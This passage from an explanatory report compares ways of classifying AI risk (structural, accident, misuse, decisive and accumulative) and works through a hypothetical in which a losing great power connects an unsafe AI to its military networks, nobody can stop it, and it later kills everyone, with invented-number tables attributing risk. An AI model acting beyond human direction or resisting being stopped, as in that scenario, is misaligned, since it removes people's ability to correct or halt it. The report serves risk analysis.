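In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed the idea of structural risk to describe harm that AI causes indirectly. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain it, a misuse risk comes from someone deliberately using AI to do harm, an accident risk comes from a fault or oversight, and a structural risk comes from how AI "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". Suppose an AI system can locate a rival's nuclear submarines. Even if the system works perfectly and its owner never intends to attack, the rival could fear losing its ability to retaliate and put its other missiles on high alert.

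Structural risks and existential risk factors overlap but are defined differently. A risk is structural because of how AI causes the harm, while a risk factor is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely. A structural effect might therefore cause only minor wars that leave existential risk unchanged. An accident could be a risk factor without being structural if, for example, a malfunctioning drone killed a foreign leader and started a great power war.

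Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat AI itself as a risk factor. They propose that it could raise the risk from nuclear weapons, pandemics and other known dangers without ever reaching human-level intelligence. They identify ways this could happen but do not estimate how much the risk would rise, and they mostly set aside how AI could reduce the same dangers. Their paper therefore supports taking the indirect risk seriously, but cannot show that AI raises existential risk on balance.

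The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of AI risk by how the catastrophe unfolds. In a decisive risk, an advanced system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A war could be one of the smaller harms or the final shock.

Some of these cases fit a broader definition of losing control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it without any AI gaining it. If rivalry over AI led two governments into a war that neither wanted, both would have lost some control, even if all their weapons worked as directed. This report's narrower definition of loss of control requires AI systems that people cannot direct or stop.

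### One chain under each scheme

Suppose two great powers each fear that the other will build superintelligence first. One bombs the other's data centres, starting a war. The country under attack is losing, so it connects an unsafe AI system to its military networks. Nobody can stop the system, and a few years after the war it kills everyone. The table shows how different schemes classify this chain of events.

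| Scheme | Classification |
|---|---|
| Direct risk or risk factor | AI is the direct risk, and the rivalry and war are risk factors |
| What kills people | AI |
| How the catastrophe starts | Conflict, or rivalry over AI if one looks further back |
| War and loss of control as separate outcomes | Both, one after the other |
| Accident, misuse or structural risk | The release is an accident, and the pressure that led to it is structural |
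| Decisive or accumulative risk | Decisive if the system could have killed everyone without the earlier damage, otherwise accumulative |
| Great power or smaller conflict | Great power conflict, so it falls outside Kempkey and colleagues' third sub-hypothesis |

Small changes to the story would alter several of these answers. The war fails the sufficiency test because the system would have been dangerous in peacetime too, but the war would count as a direct risk if the losing country had used the system as a weapon and it had killed everyone during the fighting. If the government had released the system for revenge on the whole world, the release would be misuse instead of an accident. If the war had been between two smaller states, the chain would fit Kempkey and colleagues' third sub-hypothesis.

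The labels don't show how much risk each part of the chain contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the war is 10%. The chance that somebody releases an unsafe system is 20% with a war and 5% without one, and half of those releases kill everyone. The total risk of extinction is then 3.25%. Ending the rivalry would lower the chance of war to 4% and the chance of a peacetime release to 2%.

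| What people prevent | Remaining risk | Attributable risk |
|---|---|---|
| The war | 2.5% | 0.75 points |
| The rivalry | 1.36% | 1.89 points |
| Any release of an unsafe system | 0% | 3.25 points |

The attributable risks overlap, so they add up to more than the total risk. If risks are listed by what kills people, all 3.25 points go under AI and none under war. Anyone using that list to choose between safety research and diplomacy would also need to know that ending the rivalry would remove more than half of the AI risk.
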